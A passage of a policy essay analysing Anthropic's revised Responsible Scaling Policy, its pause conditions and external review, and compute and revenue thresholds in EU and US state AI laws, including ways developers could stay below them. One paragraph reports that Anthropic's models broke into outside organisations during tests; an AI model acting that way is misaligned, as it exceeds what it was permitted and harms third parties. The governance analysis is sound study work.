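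The same revision weakened a trigger. The first policy required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but the second only required it to evaluate the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic said that the level of this ability it had originally chosen did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed the duty itself by revising its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had always excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It applied the standard for the first time later that month.

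Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the few employees able to steal an ASL-3 model would add little risk, because it expected the danger from such models to come from large numbers of people getting past their safeguards. That may be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it, and it did not need approval from any outside authority.

### Why Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment

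On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that judging whether models had crossed its thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, without the commitment to pause.

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could provide alone. Biology is an example of the ambiguity, which Karnofsky calls a "grey zone". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, but neither those results nor a long laboratory trial settled how dangerous the models were. By the time the trial ended, more powerful models were available.

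On the safeguards, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

The ambiguity alone was a weak reason to drop the pause commitment, because Anthropic had already dealt with it by applying ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, at what it called reasonable cost. The lack of achievable safeguards was a much better reason, because a company that cannot build the required safeguards would have to pause indefinitely. That lack also means Anthropic removed the commitment just before it was likely to become burdensome.

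Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. That version was apparently still in force in mid-November, when the latest entry Zinner found on the company's policy page was an August risk report (*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Appendix A contains the exceptions, which are duties triggered by competitors' conduct or progress.

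| Scenario | Condition | Duty | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until it does |
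| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the lead scenario, the word "imminently" allows the duty to arise before the dangerous model exists, but the rest of the condition is much harder to meet. The duty begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors, and it ends once Anthropic stops believing it has the lead, so doubt favours continuing at both stages. The policy does not specify how many months count as "soon" or how long a lead must be to count as "significant".

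The standard for resuming work in this scenario is also high. At this level of capability, the industry recommendations call for security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, controls that bind even the chief executive, and evidence that nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals. A company could easily need many months to meet these requirements.

When competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic loses less by being careful, since they bear similar burdens. But the condition covers all competitors at or near the frontier, so the duty doesn't arise if even one of them is careless. The third scenario applies to individual safeguards and could bring steady improvements, but it never requires Anthropic to stop.

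None of the three requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a competitor that has poor safeguards. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and also the one in which Anthropic believes a pause by one company would achieve the least. Anthropic also has no duty to delay when it cannot tell how close its competitors are.

### When a model counts as highly capable

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The ability to help someone make biological weapons does not by itself make a model "highly capable". Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models with that ability, but Appendix A does not require a delay.

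A model can cross the research threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, provided that:

- the pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations;
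- automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling;
- progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. At double speed, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

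The July revision excluded a case raised in discussion, in which AI keeps progress from slowing but does not speed it up. Suppose progress on some index has been 10 points a year and would have slowed to 5 without AI, but stays at 10 because AI does much of the research. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold is not met. The exclusion is consistent with Anthropic's aim of capturing AI that improves itself faster and faster. It also allows the company to depend heavily on AI to do its research without having a "highly capable" model.

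### The threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. As Zinner reports, it based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

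The evidence on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been close for months. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which read a less redacted version of the relevant section, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

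Counting expected progress has a clear advantage because benchmarks show acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and according to METR, the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

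Even so, the announcement probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic did not say when it expected the future models, so it is unclear whether one is imminent. A delay would also be required only if there were clear evidence that no competitor was close. A week later, OpenAI released its first model rated High for self-improvement. That rating does not correspond to Anthropic's threshold, but it makes a clear and lasting lead harder to show. The duty to match careful competitors would apply only if there were strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk, which seems at least as hard to find.

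Meeting the threshold does bring other plans into effect. Anthropic intends to pursue ambitious security research, record all its critical AI development work, use AI to search those records for threats, and test its models more systematically for dangerous tendencies. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy, probably these plans.

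### A six-month lead and nine months of work

Suppose Anthropic develops a highly capable model six months before its nearest competitor would, needs nine months to build the safeguards, and stops work on more capable models while it builds them. Suppose it also considers any lead longer than two months significant.

If the competitor continues at its normal speed, the lead shrinks by a month every month. After four months the lead is down to two months, and the duty ends with five months of work on the safeguards remaining. Anthropic may then continue without them. Even if any lead at all counted as significant, the duty would end after six months, three months before the safeguards were finished.

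| Competitor's speed during the pause | Lead after nine months | Duty to delay ends | Safeguards ready by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none (three months behind) | after 4 months | no, 5 months short |
| Half | 1.5 months | after 8 months | no, 1 month short |
| One third | 3 months | after 9 months | yes |
| Fully paused | 6 months | after 9 months | yes |

In general, let *L* be the lead, *m* the shortest lead that counts as significant, *S* the time needed for safeguards, and *v* the competitor's speed as a fraction of normal. The duty lasts long enough if *vS* is no more than *L* − *m*. Here the competitor must slow to 4/9, or about 44 percent, of its normal speed.

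Anthropic could also start earlier. If it had completed five months of work on the safeguards before the duty arose, the remaining four months would just fit. This gives the company a good reason to prepare early. It could also keep more of its lead by continuing some development during the delay, since the policy requires delay only "as needed".

The owner of an idle coal mine postpones a duty by pausing, but Anthropic would fulfill its duty by pausing, and the pause would then end that duty. This could happen without bad faith, so even a rule like the German Civil Code's, against deliberately bringing about the event that ends a duty, would not help. The pause delays the dangerous model for a few months, but once the duty ends, both companies may still build one with unfinished safeguards.

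Anthropic seems to have suffered a similar loss when it held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this. Amodei was defending the company's record and had a reason to stress the loss, but his estimate is consistent with the arithmetic.

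### Who decides whether the conditions hold

Anthropic itself makes nearly all the judgements on which its pause commitment depends. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on risk assessments and the plans that follow from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, have a smaller role.

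| Question | Evidence | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a model highly capable? | Tests, the rate of progress, forecasts | Anthropic, with final approval of the assessment by the two executives | External review in some cases |
| Does Anthropic have a lead? | Competitors' releases and whatever it knows of their unreleased work | Anthropic; Appendix A names no particular person | Only if the risk report discusses competitors |
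| Is the evidence "clear" or "strong" enough? | The same material | Anthropic | No separate check |
| Is the risk contained? | Anthropic's written argument | The two executives, plus the board and Trust if the argument relies heavily on the risk from other developers | External review in some cases |

Anthropic's lead is especially hard to judge because competitors keep their most advanced models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. The people making that judgement work for a company that would lose revenue if they concluded it was far ahead. Karnofsky described similar pressure over the old capability thresholds.

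As internal checks, Anthropic shares full risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. It also plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

### When outsiders must review a risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must obtain an external review if the report covers highly capable models and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

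The redaction condition is better designed than most triggers that a company can influence. Anthropic can avoid the review by redacting less, but the public could then assess the report for itself. The capability condition lacks this advantage, because a company can avoid the review by deciding that its models are not highly capable, without disclosing anything more.

The Trust can also request a review whether or not the conditions hold, and since April 2026 reviewers have needed its approval. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything that the public version omits and may publish their disagreements as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

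The main weakness of the review is that Anthropic doesn't have to wait for it before proceeding. The two executives approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week of that. Anthropic then asks them to comment within 30 days. A critical review could still embarrass the company or persuade it to change course. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board sees the report.

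METR, an outside reviewer, concluded that the public version of the August report understated how much AI research had accelerated. Only someone with access to the private figures could have established this. Anthropic had not yet announced that it had met the threshold, so its policy does not seem to have required it to allow the review at that point.

### Whether one company's pause would help

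Anthropic defends the new policy mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stopped and the others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Karnofsky makes the same case against a unilateral pause, and the escape clause in his Carnegie primer was meant to address much the same problem.

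The argument is strongest for a company that is behind. If Anthropic trails a careless competitor by six months, its pause does not delay the first dangerous model. With a six-month lead, a pause can postpone that model by up to six months, until the competitor builds it, and governments or other companies could use the time to prepare. By this reasoning, the duty to pause should end when the lead disappears, although this assumes that nobody else will slow down in response to the pause.

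A leading company can also speed up its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a company's good safety practices because they want the same employees and customers. He thinks this works better when the company is ahead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) replies that if a company can still set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts, it has less reason to race for first.

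### The criticism and the replies

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke commitments on which people had based important decisions, and describes flexibility as the basic principle of the new version of the policy. In an October 2026 list of complaints about the company, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about the risk.

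Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, reach a more favourable conclusion. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it will not follow. But they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they note that the new reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

A company that expects to break a promise should say so before anyone relies on it further. But saying so does not restore what people lost by relying on the promise, and it gives them a reason to trust the replacement less. Anthropic's board can change Appendix A too, after consulting the Trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

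According to thezvi, Amodei answered Calvin by pointing to choices that had lost Anthropic money or time, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological requests aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that the losses were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the choices. The choices show that Anthropic will sometimes give up an advantage, but not that it would do so whenever its old policy would have required it.

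### Pauses outside the trigger

Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer even when Appendix A does not require a pause. This is a statement of intent, and the company could comply by considering a pause and deciding against it.

Even so, Anthropic has stopped work several times when it had no duty to. In summer 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Appendix A could not have required these pauses or the earlier delay of Mythos, because Anthropic had not designated any model as highly capable at that time. The summer pauses, like OpenAI's that summer, were prompted by incidents rather than by a capability threshold.

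On 30 November Amodei announced further delays. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to better protect model weights and move technical staff to safety work. Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

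Outsiders can verify little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, that safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month. Tech Trenches believes the delay is real because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

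Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. In his response to the essay, thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise this or why it would act on it. Appendix A does not explain this either, since it would not require a company that had reached that conclusion to delay while it was level with a careless competitor.

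Tech Trenches reports that Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If every developer waited equally long, a six-month lead would stay at six months, so the law would avoid the main weakness of a pause by Anthropic alone. But it would not cover foreign developers. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

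## AI laws triggered by training compute and revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether a model has reached one of their capability thresholds. Legislators in Europe and the United States have instead tied duties to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Three American states also consider the developer's revenue. Compute and revenue are easier to measure than dangerous abilities, but a developer can influence both, and a model can become more dangerous without either rising.

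### Why legislators count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before it has a model to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak it achieves. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of their peak, reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

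The second method works for many large language models. It multiplies the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations.

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so training compute is an early indicator of capability. Because developers book chips months ahead, a regulator can apply the trigger before training begins. Air-pollution authorities count a plant's potential emissions for much the same reason.

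### The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

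The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can use a voluntary code to show that it complies. According to the unofficial copy of the *Code of Practice* published by Zacherl (2025), signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market. They must also base the decision to proceed on whether the risk is acceptable.

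Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for later training and for generating private synthetic data, even samples they discard. They can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate reward models.

The compute count covers the model's whole life, unlike a boiler owner's allowance of hours, which resets each year. A developer that trains a model in December and January therefore cannot divide the total between two years.

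Before starting the main training run, the provider must estimate the total training compute. If it expects to exceed 10^25 floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. If it expects to stay below that threshold, it must keep monitoring its compute use. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider.

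When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model, it may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It may submit test results or forecasts to show that the model is less capable than expected from its training compute. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

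This is sensible for a rough trigger, since the company must report the model first and argue for an exemption afterwards. But the standard for "most advanced" rises as competitors build stronger models, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations becomes easier to exempt even though it is no less dangerous than before.

The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

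### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

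Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's law originally covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $400 million on training but had no revenue would have been a large developer under the original law, but is not one under the amended law.

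Illinois followed in July 2026. The signed law has the same compute and revenue tests. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
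|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^25, rebuttable | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Period for compute | Whole life of the model | Original run plus later modifications | Same as California | Same as California |
| Revenue needed for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same as California | Same as California |
| Affiliates' revenue | Irrelevant | Included | Included | Included |
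| Main heavier duties | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file a disclosure statement | Publish a safety framework and follow it; undergo a yearly audit |

Smaller frontier developers also have some duties. In California, they must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports, as does the engrossed Illinois bill, a version from before final passage. None of these developers may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and report regularly on the risks of using models internally.

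The framework duty makes a voluntary promise enforceable. In New York, a large developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that ignored its pause commitment would probably have broken the law, but one that deleted the commitment first probably would not have.

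The heavier American duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model for heavier duties even if it is below the compute threshold.

### Smaller training runs and more computation in use

The simplest way to stay below a compute threshold is to train less. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations avoids the EU's presumption and the duty to notify. If its model matches the most advanced ones, the model is still in the systemic-risk class, and the provider must comply. But outsiders may not realise this until the Commission investigates. The American laws contain no similar capability test.

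The European Commission accepts a provider's best estimate of training compute if it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, so a model slightly over the threshold can be reported as under it. For example, a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. The company must document its assumptions, which makes a deliberately low estimate riskier.

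A developer can also train a smaller model and have it compute for longer each time someone uses it, for example by working through many possible answers to a question. None of the four laws counts this computation towards the model's training total, except that the EU counts it if the developer uses the answers as private training data.

The extra cost of each answer limits how far a commercial developer will go with this method. Suppose the smaller model saves $50 million in training but costs one cent more per answer. The saving is gone after five billion answers, which a popular chatbot could reach quickly. Someone planning a cyberattack might need only a million answers, at an extra cost of $10,000. The method is therefore cheapest when a few very good answers could do the most harm.

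### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The smaller model can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute.

The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the smaller model's total, but include the compute used to generate the teacher's answers unless the resulting data is public. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 operations, generating its answers took 10^24, and training the smaller model on them took 8 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

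If the same company makes both models, another passage may still bring the smaller one under the rules. The guidelines treat all of a provider's development work after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and mention distillation as one technique that makes it hard to say where one model ends. It is unclear how this fits with leaving the teacher model out of the compute count. This difficulty does not arise when a company distils another company's model.

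According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original 2025 text of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The definitions in the amended law contain no such clause, and according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, California's law does not explicitly cover distilled models either.

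A company that trained the teacher model is still a frontier developer in all three states, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models. It can release the distilled model without the transparency report that the teacher would need. A company that only distils other people's models may have no duties. To the extent that the distilled model keeps the teacher's dangerous abilities, the company avoids these duties without reducing the danger.

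### Modifying an existing model in steps

Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and two later modifications use 0.9 × 10^25 each. Each modification is below the limit of a third of the original compute (1 × 10^25), but together they use 1.8 × 10^25, or 60 percent of the original.

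| Who makes the modifications | How the compute compares | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider makes both | All of it counts, 4.8 × 10^25 in total | Same model, and the provider's duties continue |
| One other company makes both | 30 percent each, 60 percent together | Unclear |
| Two unrelated companies make one each | 30 percent each, or 23 percent for the second if the first modification counts as part of its starting model | Probably neither becomes a provider |

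The guidelines' section on modifiers does not specify whether to add up the compute one company uses in successive modifications. A good argument for adding it up is that the one-third figure is only a guide to whether the model has changed significantly, and 60 percent more compute changes the model just as much in two steps as in one. US air regulators combine related changes to a plant for a similar reason. But a company could reply that each modification starts from a new original model, and the text does not rule this out.

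If the reply were correct, the compute allowed for each modification would grow with the model's total. Three modifications, each using just under a third of the total so far, would multiply the compute by almost (4/3)³, or about 2.37. The original 3 × 10^25 FLOP would become about 7.1 × 10^25 without any modifier exceeding the one-third limit.

If the modifier cannot learn or estimate the original model's compute, the limit becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold for a model with systemic risk, or about 0.33 × 10^25. The first step in the example is well above this, so the company would become a provider immediately. It can avoid the duty by finding out the original model's compute, which the original developer may prefer to keep secret.

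A small modification can also take a model across the EU threshold. If training the original model took 0.8 × 10^25 operations and another company adds 0.25 × 10^25, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The addition is only 31 percent of the original, so the second company is probably not a provider, and the first company's model never reached 10^25. The Commission could still decide that the modification was significant, or designate the model.

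The American laws expressly count the computing power a developer uses for later modifications together with that of the original training run. A company that trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and later adds 0.3 × 10^26 therefore has a frontier model. If a second company adds the 0.3 × 10^26, it is less certain whether that company is a frontier developer, because California and New York define one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and the second company used less than a third of it.

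An amendment published by the Illinois General Assembly would have counted an unaffiliated person who modified a frontier model as a frontier developer if that person met the definition for the modified version. The engrossed version of the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not include this clause among its definitions.

### Separate companies, low revenue and other markets

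All three states add together the revenues of companies that control one another or are under common control. A developer with $800 million in revenue therefore cannot escape the American revenue test by dividing its sales between two subsidiaries. The same rule means that a new AI company owned by a large retailer can count as large before it has sold anything.

If a technology company with very large revenue owns a minority stake in an AI laboratory but does not control it, the rule counts only the revenue of the laboratory and its affiliates, not the investor's.

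The laws apply the affiliate rule to revenue but not to compute, so it does not settle how to treat training split between affiliates. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.6 × 10^26 operations and its sister company adds another 0.6 × 10^26. New York's law and the engrossed Illinois bill both define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so a regulator could treat the two companies as one developer. California's act has no such definition of its own. In the EU, work that another company does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's.

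The revenue test also lags. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in March 2027 does not count as a large developer until January 2028, and could release several models in between. It is unlikely to hold down its sales to avoid the duties, since publishing a framework costs far less than giving up much of its revenue. The more serious gap is that the test misses a well-funded laboratory that builds a dangerous model before it has many customers. California legislators widened this gap while drafting the law by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

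Where a model is sold and how it is used can also affect whether these laws apply. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the markets where its model may be used, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the other company becomes the provider. The Commission counts a developer's own use of a model as placing it on the market if the model is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, so a model used only for research may not count. The American laws cover internal use, though New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

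### Whether developers have stayed below on purpose

A cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations would suggest that developers were limiting their training to avoid the rules. Nobody appears to have published a convincing test for this. Such a test would be difficult because leading companies rarely disclose their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish 9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^26.

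Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind AI models, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally the stronger model. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from reinforcement learning, applied after the initial training, than from a larger initial run. Scaling up reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and preparation, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a product.

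These engineering and commercial reasons explain the fall, so it is not evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid a legal trigger. GPT-5 came out more than seven weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, and its training probably still used far more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The case shows that a compute trigger can miss an improvement even when no developer is trying to avoid the trigger.

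### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend compute triggers in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is related to capability, easy to measure, known before deployment and fairly hard to reduce without losing performance. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification and closer testing, but they do not think it should determine on its own which safeguards a developer needs.

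Hooker (2024), who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, takes a much more sceptical view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because smaller models improve with better data, better training methods and more computation when they are run. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

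The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in size. Llama's training used about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's used about 3.5 trillion, so the Commission's formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. If compute keeps falling at this pace, fivefold in about eight months, a fixed threshold could soon exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

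Later developments have strengthened Hooker's point about computation done while a model is in use. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rules based on training compute become less reliable as developers get more of their gains from computation after training. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but still considers a compute criterion the most suitable way for now to decide which models count as general-purpose.

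Heim and Koessler's argument is strong for the use they recommend. Missing a dangerous model is less serious if the regulator can find it another way, and covering a harmless one does less harm if its provider can ask for an exemption. The EU has both procedures. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to the three American laws, which use compute as a fixed boundary. These laws mostly require developers to disclose information and follow a framework they write themselves, so misclassifying a model does less harm than it would under a law requiring a halt. But even those duties don't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

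Revenue does not solve this problem, because it measures a company's ability to bear the cost of a duty and is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in the law's findings, which state that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold without a new statute. New York's new AI office will be able to use its annual reports, starting in January 2028, to recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them.
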